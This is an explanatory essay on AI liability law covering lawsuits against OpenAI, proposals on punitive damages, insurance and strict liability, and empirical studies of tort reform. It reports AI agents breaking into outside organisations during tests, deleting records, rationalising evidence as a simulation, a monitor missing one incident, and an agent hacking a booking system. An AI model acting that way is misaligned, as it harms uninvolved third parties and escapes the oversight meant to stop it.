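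In February 2026 a judge grouped 12 suits against OpenAI, including Raine's, and paused further legal challenges to the complaints until a trial judge took over. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the 12 suits. By 1 December the group had grown to 33, and Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing them. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, which would put it outside product liability law. The families argue that it is a product with a defective design.

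Florida sued OpenAI in June over what it had told the public, and the attorneys general of eight states brought separate but coordinated suits in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main allegation is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states say the app's age rating of 12 or 13 and over was one of these false reassurances. No court has yet decided whether the states are right, but if they are, the company was weakening its own warnings, since a parent who believes that a chatbot is safe for a 13-year-old has little reason to study a notice about its risks.

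### When the victim is not the user

Other plaintiffs argue that OpenAI should have warned the police. On 10 February 2026 a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Seven lawsuits from the families of the dead and injured allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence and failed to report it, according to Michigan Public (2026). Later complaints allege that public-relations officials overruled the safety team's recommendation to contact the authorities. OpenAI disputes this version of events, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting* (2026).

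A message on the shooter's screen could not have warned the victims. A report to the police might have helped, because officers can investigate and intervene. But reporting every user a filter flags would also produce many false reports. OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If a filter wrongly flagged one user in 100,000 each week, and the company reported all of them, police would receive 7,000 false reports a week. If the allegations about Tumbler Ridge are true, the grounds for a report there were stronger than a filter's flag alone, because people at the company had reviewed the account and recommended a report.

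OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a similar claim over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In a third case, plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT played a role in a man killing his mother and himself. Judge Richard Seeborg allowed the case to continue in April alongside related state suits. He was ruling on whether the cases overlapped, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), and did not decide whether OpenAI was responsible.

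AI agents can harm strangers even when their users mean no harm. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that a man in Australia asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The person who lost the place had no chance to approve or refuse.

Much more serious intrusions happened during developers' own safety tests. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack on 21 July 2026. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and published a much fuller analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

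In all four incidents, Anthropic had given the model a hacking exercise against a fictional target and said it had no internet access. The model did have access, because an outside partner's test environment was misconfigured.

| Model | What it did | How it interpreted the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation despite strong evidence against this |
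| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts | Thought it was on a copy of the internet, and stopped when it realised it was not |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic has not yet analysed this incident as closely |

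Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It had reported milder forms of both behaviours in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes with its models, but its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. A careful reader of the system cards could have known about the tendency without being able to predict the intrusions.

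Anthropic then reran parts of the incidents but gave the models different evidence, which comes close to testing whether a warning works on a model. When Anthropic made it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue after seeing clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A specific statement about what is off limits may therefore help, but a developer would be unwise to depend on it. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

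Physical and technical barriers look more dependable here. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and its tests suggest its new live monitors would catch such behaviour. However, one of its after-the-fact monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Isolation can also be the wrong safeguard when a test needs internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and saw it take unauthorised actions.

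Disclosure had some value afterwards. Other developers could search their own records for similar incidents, as Anthropic urged, and Anthropic has given METR, an outside research group, wide access to investigate. But a company can only disclose what it has found. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which happened in January and became known in August. A later search covered about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

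Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected, but by then the models had entered their systems and, in one case, deleted records. The organisations had not agreed to any terms of use for these tests, and a notice to Claude users would not have reached them.

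## How liability is supposed to work when harm cannot be undone

The organisations that Claude models broke into could in principle sue. A lawsuit compensates the victim, and the prospect of one gives a company a reason to take care before anybody gets hurt. Damages can do both reasonably well when the harm is a deleted database.

Compensation cannot repair irreversible harm such as death, and American law doesn't require payment for the full loss. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor, says that awards for a death leave out what the life was worth to the person who died. They therefore tend to be lower than the roughly $10 million at which American regulators value a life.

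Liability can still deter harm that cannot be undone. A haulage company that fears a large award may fix its trucks' brakes, even though the award would do nothing for a dead pedestrian. But the threat works only if the company expects somebody to sue and expects to have the money to pay. If a technology caused human extinction, there would be no plaintiff and no court. The developer's managers would die too, which gives them some reason to be careful, but much less than the deaths of eight billion other people should.

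### When lawsuits work better than rules

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell asked when a society should rely on lawsuits and when it should set safety rules in advance. He weighed four factors: whether companies know more than officials about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

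The case for liability is stronger when companies know more than regulators, because liability lets a company choose its own precautions and makes it pay when they fail. Frontier AI is a good example. Weil prefers liability mainly because it doesn't require anyone in government to know which steps would make a system safe. He doubts that an agency could hire enough experts to catch up with the leading developers. He also thinks the developers themselves don't yet know how to build safe systems, and he wants them to be responsible for finding out.

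The case for rules over liability is stronger when those responsible could not pay for the harm or have a good chance of never being sued. Both conditions also apply to frontier AI. If a terrorist used a downloaded model to help make a weapon, the police might never find the computer, let alone establish whose model was on it.

Liability is usually cheaper to run than inspection, because courts spend money only after somebody is hurt, while inspectors have to check everyone. This advantage matters less in an industry with a handful of frontier developers, because supervising all of them closely would cost little compared with the damage one of them could do.

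Shavell concluded that serious risks often call for both, since neither fully makes up for its own weaknesses.

### A trillion-dollar harm and a company worth $100 billion

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) looks more closely at harm too large for the injurer to pay for. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a new model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, and a $300 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would lower expected harm (the probability multiplied by the size of the loss) from $1 billion to $500 million. That $500 million reduction is more than the precaution costs, so the developer should take it.

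The developer can't lose more than the $100 billion it has, so a trillion-dollar harm would cost it only $100 billion. Under strict liability, halving the chance of that harm reduces its expected loss by only $50 million (0.0005 × $100 billion). If it cares only about money, it will decline the precaution.

Negligence does slightly better here, despite its reputation as the weaker rule. A court that understood the figures would consider it negligent to skip the precaution. A developer that took it would owe nothing even if the disaster happened, so the precaution would remove all $100 million of its expected liability, rather than half as under strict liability. That is still too little to justify the precaution financially. Shavell found more generally that companies need fewer assets under negligence than under strict liability to have a reason to take proper care. This developer would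 have to be worth $300 billion under negligence and $600 billion under strict liability.

The advantage disappears if the court doesn't know the precaution exists. Strict liability also rewards precautions that no judge or plaintiff has thought of, and a technology this new may have many of them.

A higher share price wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because a developer's value depends heavily on what investors expect it to earn, and they would expect much less after it caused a catastrophe. A developer worth $100 billion on the day of the disaster might be worth $20 billion by the time the victims won their case. Some managers would buy the precaution anyway because they care about more than money, but the threat of a lawsuit would have little to do with their decision.

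### Collecting the money before the catastrophe

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risks through lawsuits over smaller accidents. A disaster that killed a million people would bankrupt the developer and leave most of the damage uncompensated. But the developer may first cause an accident it can pay for. If that accident could easily have gone much worse, Weil wants the jury to add punitive damages for the worse outcomes the developer risked. These damages would be meant to charge developers for risk rather than punish them, so they would not require malice.

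The expected awards should add up to the expected harm that no court could collect. For a single kind of accident, this means:

punitive damages = expected uncollectable harm ÷ chance of an accident the developer can pay for

Suppose the flaw behind the trillion-dollar risk also has a 10% chance of causing a small accident, such as a break-in that costs its victims $50 million. After a catastrophe, the developer could pay only $100 billion, leaving $900 billion uncollectable. With a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe, the expected uncollectable damages are $900 million. Dividing that by the 10% chance of the small accident gives punitive damages of $9 billion, on top of the $50 million in compensation.

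If the developer had taken the precaution, the award would have been $4.5 billion. Since the accident happens 10% of the time, the precaution saves the developer $450 million in expected punitive damages. With the $50 million it would save anyway, the total is $500 million, which equals society's gain. The developer now has good reason to spend the $300 million.

Someone has to set the limit above which damages count as uncollectable. Weil told Filan that his paper put this limit at $1 trillion, but that the largest insurance policies currently seem to cover around $10 billion. Weil would have courts start with a low limit and raise it for a developer that proved it could buy more cover.

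Weil would also concentrate the awards on accidents where preventive measures would reduce the catastrophic risk too. A model that escapes from a test and hacks a stranger is a good candidate for a large award, because better containment would help prevent both that kind of accident and a catastrophe. A chatbot's misstatement of an airline's bereavement policy would not justify a large award on these grounds. The formula would assign each kind of accident a share of the uncollectable harm, and the shares would add up to the whole.

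### Near misses, juries and the Constitution

When small accidents are unlikely, the award can be too large for the developer to pay. The developer in the example can pay it only if the chance of such an accident is about 1% or more.

| Chance of a small accident | Punitive award needed | Can the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1.8 billion | Yes |
| 10% | $9 billion | Yes |
| 1% | $90 billion | Barely |
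| 0.1% | $900 billion | No |

Models broke into outside systems several times in 2026, so near misses happen for some kinds of lost control. A failed attempt at a biological weapon might also count as a near miss, if anybody found out. But a model that behaved well until nobody could stop it would leave courts no near miss to rule on. Weil doesn't want to rely on liability alone, and accepts safety rules as long as they don't replace liability.

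By Weil's own figures, the award could exceed everything the developer owns. In an example he gave Filan, a system has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people, and a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. At $10 million a life, the expected harm is $1 billion from the first risk and $80 billion from the second, even without counting future generations. A developer worth $100 billion could pay for both only if the small accident was at least 81% likely. Weil would presumably say that such a model shouldn't be on the market yet. He wants a developer that sees a one-in-a-million chance of extinction to wait six months for better tools, and to be "as cautious as I would be if I owned the world". But once the award exceeds what the developer owns, increasing it doesn't deter the developer any further.

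A developer might also prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose it could spend $50 million to cut the chance of a break-in from 10% to 1%, leaving the catastrophic risk unchanged. If juries kept awarding $9 billion, its expected punitive damages would fall from $900 million to $90 million, though people would be barely safer. Weil's plan to concentrate awards on accidents whose fixes would also reduce the catastrophic risk is meant to prevent this, and it should help where the link is obvious. But the developer will usually understand the link better than the court, and it has an incentive to look for fixes that prevent only the accidents that lead to lawsuits.

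The jury also has to estimate a tiny probability. Weil expects each side to bring experts, as they already do for damages that are hard to measure, such as pain and suffering. The jury would have to estimate only how much risk this developer should have seen in this system when it released it, not the chance that AI in general will destroy humanity. The way the system failed is some evidence of what the developer should have seen. Weil argues that individual verdicts can be wrong without undermining the approach, provided juries aren't biased in one direction overall.

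That condition is harder to meet than it may seem. If juries were as likely to overestimate a risk tenfold as to underestimate it tenfold, the average award would be about five times too high, because (10 + 0.1) ÷ 2 is 5.05. Developers would then hold back some models that were worth releasing. People who think existing law badly underprices these risks may not mind, but that is a large error for a system meant to price risk.

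American constitutional law may be the biggest obstacle. Weil acknowledges that courts currently require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and that due process limits how far those damages can exceed compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. Under the formula, the punitive award would be $9 billion without the precaution and $4.5 billion with it, but if compensation were $50 million, a court applying the nine-times limit would cut either award to $450 million. The punitive damages would then give the developer no more reason than before to halve the risk of catastrophe.

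In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court let stand a $10 million punitive award on $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. That decision supports Weil's argument. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not punish a company directly for harming people who are not parties to the lawsuit, which would rule out punishing it directly for harm that a catastrophe could have done to such people but didn't.

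Weil told Filan that tort law could do the job "with some tweaks", but getting around the ratio would take a larger change. A legislature could make success more likely by writing the calculation into a statute, because part of the Court's concern is that defendants lack fair notice of how large a penalty might be.

### Making developers insure

Compulsory insurance is a more familiar response to defendants who can't pay, and most American states require drivers to buy it. In the trillion-dollar example, an insurer that covered the whole loss and could check whether the developer had taken the precaution would cut the premium by about $500 million if it had. If the insurer couldn't check, the developer would pay the same premium either way and lose even the $50 million incentive it had before. Shavell's work suggests that insurance improves safety only when insurers can observe the care a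 company takes, or find some other way to reward it.

Cristian Trout, a researcher who writes about insuring AI, built on this in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). He borrowed three features from nuclear power law. Liability would be strict, limited to a fixed maximum, and exclusive, meaning that only the developer of the frontier model pays, even if another company deployed it. These rules would apply to events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have, and developers would have to insure against such events.

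Trout would cap liability for the worst disasters because insurers won't promise unlimited sums. He wants insurers involved for more than their money, since one with billions at stake would have reason to model the risks, inspect developers and suggest improvements, and might even lobby for stricter regulation. If one company is responsible, the insurer knows whose conduct to watch and victims know whom to sue. But a bank or hospital that deploys a model carelessly would pay nothing. Weil would instead let victims sue everyone in the chain who did something abnormally dangerous, and judge the rest under negligence.

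Private insurance would do little in the trillion-dollar example. On a $10 billion policy, the precaution saves the insurer $5 million in expected claims, so the insurer has no reason to offer a discount close to $300 million. Insurance would have a much larger effect on a small developer. If a company has $100 million in assets, a $10 billion policy makes a hundred times as much money available to pay claims, and the insurer may refuse to cover a model that the company would otherwise have released. Trout doesn't present this first scheme as a substitute for regulation.

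*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes a government scheme for the risks that no private insurer would take. Every developer would have to join and pay a fee matched to its risk, and the government would promise to cover the losses. In the example, a 1-in-1,000 chance of $900 billion in uncollectable harm would cost the developer $900 million, and the precaution would cut that fee to $450 million. The $450 million saving, plus the $50 million the developer saves anyway, again matches society's gain.

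Developers pay Trout's fee whether or not an accident happens, so it doesn't depend on near misses and works even for the risk of extinction. The government's promise to pay would be worthless after an extinction, and the fee for that risk would really be a tax. Trout suggests spending the proceeds on safety research. Developers would contribute to the projects they found most useful, and the government would add public money according to how much support each project had attracted.

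To set the fees, the government would survey experts, including the developers' own. Nobody can check their answers against a record of catastrophes, so Trout would use a scoring method that rewards people for giving answers that prove more common than the group predicted. The method is meant to encourage honesty, but it can't supply knowledge the experts lack. Suppose half of them put a risk at 1 in 100 and half at 1 in 100,000. The ordinary average is about 1 in 200, which implies a fee of $4.5 billion on $900 billion of harm. The geometric average, which gives equal weight to errors in each direction, is about 1 in 3,200 and implies a fee of $285 million. Developers would lobby hard over which average to use, and a government that wanted its AI industry to grow might be tempted by the lower figure.

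Trout's and Weil's proposals both require someone to estimate the probability of an unprecedented disaster. Trout's panel would at least make that estimate before the disaster could happen, and could revise it each year.

### Rules before release

A regulator could order the developer to take the precaution. It would need the legal power to withhold permission and enough knowledge to use that power well, but not an accident, a plaintiff or a solvent defendant. Under a licensing system, a developer would have to satisfy officials before training or releasing certain models. On Shavell's analysis, such regulation is the natural choice when the harm far exceeds what the company can pay.

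The main difficulty is knowing which precautions to require. Officials might require an expensive test that finds nothing, while the developer ignores a cheap fix that only its own engineers know about. Licensing still has an advantage, because an agency can let the developer choose its methods and require it to show that they work. That would use the developer's expertise much as liability does, but before any harm occurs. Licensing would also delay some safe models, and an agency that grew close to the industry might approve some dangerous ones.

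*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the duty of care Senate negotiators discussed in September would have come with a power to block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. If the final wording also overrode ordinary negligence claims, it would give up one safeguard to get another, which goes against Shavell's analysis.

### Whether existing law is enough

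The Trump administration has mostly preferred lawsuits to new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would work better. Bessent told Congress that safety depends on creators being "liable for what they build and generate". In the autumn, Anthropic revealed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. Shortly afterwards, on 9 October, a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm.

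It isn't clear that existing law makes creators liable in the way Bessent describes. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that nobody has settled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm, or how much responsibility users share. The main federal hacking law requires intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Weil, who now teaches at the University of Houston, said an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

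Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would fill much of this gap if courts applied it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts probably won't do so under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove that a developer was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, while the industry is still working out what reasonable practice is. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

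Deven Desai, a business law professor at Georgia Tech, is more optimistic. In The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), he argued that AI programs probably do qualify for strict liability. He relied on *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case of 1868 that made people liable for the escape of anything "likely to do mischief", however careful they had been. A model breaking out of an isolated test environment is fairly similar to such an escape. Desai also thinks developers' own disclosures would help plaintiffs, including the pages of risks in Anthropic's October filing for its stock market listing.

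Desai and Calo may be closer than they appear, because Desai's strongest argument covers few systems. Courts don't treat an activity as abnormally dangerous if it is in common use, and more than a billion people use AI. Desai answers that most people have no access to the kind of rogue system he has in mind. That might persuade a court about an unreleased model, but it would be much harder to argue about ChatGPT. The Second Restatement of Torts lists an activity's value to the community as a factor for courts to consider, but the Third dropped it from the test. Calo's prediction therefore depends partly on which version a court follows, though judges may well be reluctant to burden a useful industry under either.

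### The strict liability bill and the proposals in Congress

A legislature can decide by statute whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill for states, Tsalidis (2026), *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. It would declare frontier AI development abnormally dangerous and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

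SB 3444 used nearly the same thresholds for deaths and property damage to remove liability. Under the model bill, a developer whose model contributed to 99 deaths would face the ordinary rules, but at 100 deaths it would be liable whether or not it had been careless. The bill adds up the harm from all of a developer's models over 12 months, so the deaths don't have to come from one event. A hundred unconnected deaths after bad medical advice could count as a catastrophe, if the families could prove that the models caused them. That may be a good rule, but it covers much more than the institute's example of a bioweapon.

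Under the bill, victims could sue any frontier developer that contributed to the model, including the maker of an earlier version, and collect the full amount from whichever could pay. The companies would then divide the cost among themselves. If a small developer modified a large company's model and went bankrupt, victims could still sue the large company. A developer that publishes its weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. It could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously, and its terms of service could not limit a claim. Businesses and users that only deploy or use the model would be exempt from the new liability but not from existing law.

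Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) defends the approach mainly by arguing that victims can't prove negligence when only a few companies have the evidence. This is a strong point, and the European Union's product directive tries to solve the same problem by making companies disclose evidence. The institute also expects strict liability to give developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. This is doubtful for the largest harms, because the bill doesn't require insurance or provide for punitive damages. The developer in the trillion-dollar example would still save only $50 million by taking the precaution. The incentive would be real for a $5 billion or $50 billion disaster, which a large developer could pay for.

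Representative Lori Trahan released a similar federal proposal, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, on 7 October. It is a discussion draft, which legislators circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported that it would make it easier for third parties to sue when a developer's agent harms them. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Because the draft covers harm by agents and does not require a hundred deaths, it would apply to incidents like the Hugging Face hack. This matters for deterrence because a company that survives a lawsuit can learn from it.

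Senators have concentrated on hacking. On 30 September, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by rogue AI agents. Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman, used it to call for new AI regulation, which put him at odds with the White House and much of his party (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). By the next day, he and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026).

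Their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the federal hacking law to address the problem of intent. A developer would be liable if it failed to use reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage. The Taiwanese news report 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* describes these standards and adds that federal and state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

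For developers this is close to a negligence rule, so it is less strict than the CLAIM Act. But it also carries criminal penalties. A company can't pay damages beyond what its assets cover, and its managers usually don't pay them, but managers can be sent to prison however little the company is worth. That threat might deter them from skipping a precaution when the risk of bankruptcy would not. However, prosecutors would have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, and no prosecution would be possible after human extinction. Criminal penalties could also make staff less willing to report incidents, which would make the disclosure laws less effective.

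### What immunity would do to these incentives

If a legislature gave developers immunity for publishing safety documents, it would weaken an already weak incentive to take precautions. In the trillion-dollar example, the precaution would save the developer nothing instead of $50 million, unless a court considered it reckless to skip the precaution. A defender of immunity could fairly reply that the public would lose very little, because $50 million was never enough to change the developer's decision.

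The reply doesn't work for disasters that the developer could pay for. Suppose the same $100 billion company has a model with a 1-in-100 chance of causing $20 billion in harm, and a $50 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution prevents $100 million in expected harm. If the developer would have to pay the full $20 billion after a disaster, the precaution also reduces its expected liability by $100 million, so it takes the precaution. With immunity, the precaution would save the developer nothing, so it wouldn't spend the $50 million. SB 3444 would have protected developers starting at $1 billion in property damage, removing liability across a range where a large company can pay and the threat of a lawsuit works fairly well.

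Immunity would also weaken the remedies for the larger harms. A bill like SB 3444 leaves small accidents to ordinary law, so a jury could in theory still award Weil's punitive damages after one. But the developer would object that it was being made to pay for the risk of a catastrophe for which the legislature had granted it immunity, and a judge might well agree. A private insurer would face few catastrophic claims and so would have little reason to inspect anything. Trout's liability cap also protects developers, but he would require them to buy insurance up to the cap, and victims could collect it without proving fault.

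Weil told Filan that it would be "a really bad outcome" if safety rules displaced tort claims, and that legislators can prevent this with a clause that preserves existing claims, as Illinois did in SB 315. Shavell reached a similar conclusion in 1984 about rules far more demanding than a duty to publish. He argued that if complying with a regulation protected companies from liability, they would do no more than it required, even where the standard was too low for a particular company's risks.

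## Evidence on whether liability and insurance prevent accidents

The case against immunity rests on the assumption that companies take more care when they expect to pay for accidents. Like the claim that people heed warnings, this has to be tested against actual behaviour. American states have changed their tort laws at different times, mostly to limit what injured people can collect, so researchers can test whether weakening liability leads to more accidents. The results are mixed for ordinary lawsuits but clearer for rules that stop small companies from using bankruptcy to avoid paying for the harm they cause.

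### Hospitals after damage caps

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, studied caps on non-economic damages, which compensate patients for losses such as pain and suffering. Caps limit these damages, but a negligent hospital still owes the patient's medical bills and lost earnings. Five states adopted caps between 2003 and 2005. Zabinski and Black compared changes in hospital safety in those states with changes in other states over the same period, using official indicators that count adverse events, such as instruments left inside patients.

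Patient safety generally fell after medical-malpractice caps took effect, according to the abstract of an earlier version in Public Citizen's *The relationship between medical-malpractice caps, patient safety, and tort law*. Relias Media reported that injuries increased but deaths did not. A researcher quoted by Medical Xpress (2022), citing the most detailed research, said preventable adverse events rose 16% after such caps.

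This is fairly good evidence that hospitals respond to liability, because it has a comparison group and a clear change in the law. But the indicators depend on what hospitals record, so a change in record-keeping could look like a change in safety. The finding also differs from earlier results on malpractice liability, which Zabinski and Black described as weak and often null in a 2015 abstract on the University of Chicago Law School's *L&E Workshop* page.

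### Two studies of accidental deaths

Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared non-motor accidental deaths across the states from 1981 to 2000 and found that four kinds of limit on liability were associated with fewer deaths. For example, caps on non-economic damages were associated with 3.5% fewer deaths, and product liability reform with 3.8% fewer. Two other reforms were associated with more deaths, but overall the reforms were associated with about 24,000 fewer.

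Rubin and Shepherd's explanation is that many defendants sell things that make people safer. A company that expects lawsuits over a medicine will charge more for it or stop making it, and some patients will go without. Doctors may avoid states where malpractice insurance is expensive, so an accident victim may not reach a specialist in time. People may also be more careful when they expect less compensation for an injury. Rubin and Shepherd could not tell which of these mechanisms was responsible.

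The estimate of 24,000 depends heavily on the method. Accidental death rates were already following different trends in different states, possibly for reasons unrelated to tort law. When Rubin and Shepherd allowed each state its own trend, three of the four reductions were no longer statistically significant, and the fourth, for damage caps, was borderline. Another of their checks implies that changing the rules on interest owed before a judgment cut accidental deaths by more than half, which is hard to believe. Public Citizen's *New Report Claiming Connection Between Cutting Legal Rights and Accidental Deaths* (2005) says a 2005 draft put the total at 14,222, and calls the work junk science. Public Citizen campaigns against limits on lawsuits, and its verdict is too harsh.

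The estimated effect of tort reform also depends on which deaths are counted. A companion study, *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd 2006), estimated that the reforms led to about 7,500 more road deaths.

Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2009), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, revisited the question with data from 1981 to 2004. They gave each state its own trend from the start and separated out drug overdoses, which rose quickly over the period and seldom lead to lawsuits. That left about 52,000 deaths a year, mostly from causes such as falls, drownings, suffocation and fires.

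The table shows how the estimated change in accidental deaths varies by method for three reforms, each of which reduces what at least some defendants owe.

| Reform | Rubin and Shepherd, main estimate | Rubin and Shepherd, with state trends | Carvell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on non-economic damages | −3.5% | −2.2% (borderline) | No clear effect |
| Subtracting the victim's insurance payments from damages | +4.7% | +3.6% | +4.5% |
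| Limiting joint and several liability | No clear effect | No clear effect | −3.3% |

The middle row is the best evidence here that liability deters. Traditionally, an injurer owes full damages even if the victim's insurer has already paid part of the loss. Many states changed this rule, so if a health insurer has paid $80,000 of a $100,000 loss, the injurer may now owe only $20,000. Both teams found more deaths after these reforms, whichever method they used. But Carvell and colleagues found that the effect faded after four or five years, and their estimate also covers laws that only let a jury hear about the insurance.

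A similar pattern appears in maternity care. The review *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* describes a study by Iizuka of hospital records from 1994 to 2007, which linked the insurance reform and caps on punitive damages to more medical complications. Caps on non-economic damages had mixed results in maternity care too.

### When limiting one defendant's liability makes another more careful

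Carvell and colleagues interpret the last row of the table as evidence that liability prevents accidents, although it appears to show the opposite. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole award from any one of the parties at fault. Suppose a small contractor is 90% responsible for a $1 million injury and a large property company is 10% responsible. The victim will usually pursue the property company for the full amount, so the contractor has little to fear. Most reforms let the victim do this only if the company bears some minimum share of the blame, often half. The property company would then owe $100,000, and the victim would have to get the other $900,000 from the contractor.

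The reform therefore reduces liability for the rich defendant and increases it for the others. Whether that prevents accidents depends on whose care matters most. Carvell and colleagues showed mathematically that accidents could rise or fall, and then found that deaths fell. The drop grew from about 2% in the first two years to 4.6% after five, as one would expect if people were slowly learning about the law. It was about as large for deaths outside hospitals, so better treatment of the injured probably doesn't explain it. Deaths fell significantly only among young children and people over 65, which suggests that landlords and others responsible for everyday safety took more care.

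Some AI proposals do the opposite. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would let victims recover their full damages from any developer that contributed to a catastrophe, and would exempt businesses that only deploy the model from the new liability. This makes victims more likely to be paid. But Carvell and colleagues' result gives reason to worry that everyone else will be less careful. This is less of a concern if only the developer could have prevented the harm.

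Rubin and Shepherd's argument is also worth considering for AI. A model that finds new drugs or fixes security flaws reduces risk, and liability could delay it or make it more expensive. But their argument is strongest when the people at risk are also the customers, who pay for liability through higher prices and lose out when a product disappears. It is much weaker for someone who never used the model and is killed in an attack it made possible.

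The hospital results are compatible with both studies of accidental deaths because Zabinski and Black mostly detected non-fatal injuries inside hospitals, which a count of deaths from falls and fires would not include. Averaging the findings from these studies into a single conclusion about tort reform would be a mistake, because different reforms change different people's incentives.

### Companies that cannot pay

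In Shavell's theory, a company with few assets has too little reason to take care, and a large company can exploit this by moving its dangerous work into a small one. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for signs that American companies did this between 1967 and 1980. Some diseases, such as those caused by asbestos, appear decades after exposure, which gives a company time to separate its assets from the dangerous work.

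Courts expanded liability in the early 1970s, the period of the *Borel* decision on asbestos. Ringleb and Wiggins linked this expansion to a substantial change in the number of small corporations entering risky sectors, and concluded that companies splitting off hazardous work may be a significant problem. The evidence is indirect, because new small firms can appear for many reasons and counting them doesn't show that workers were hurt more often. Still, it suggests a risk in relying on strict liability alone, since stricter rules also increase the reward for evading them.

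A change in Texas oil regulation is a much better test. When a well stops producing, its owner is supposed to plug it so that it doesn't leak, but an owner that goes bankrupt can leave the well for the state to deal with. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studies the effects of a law passed in 2001 that required every driller to show that money would be available for environmental costs. Drillers usually did this by buying a bond, which is an outside company's promise to pay if the driller doesn't. The rule took effect for each driller when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so drillers could not choose when to comply.

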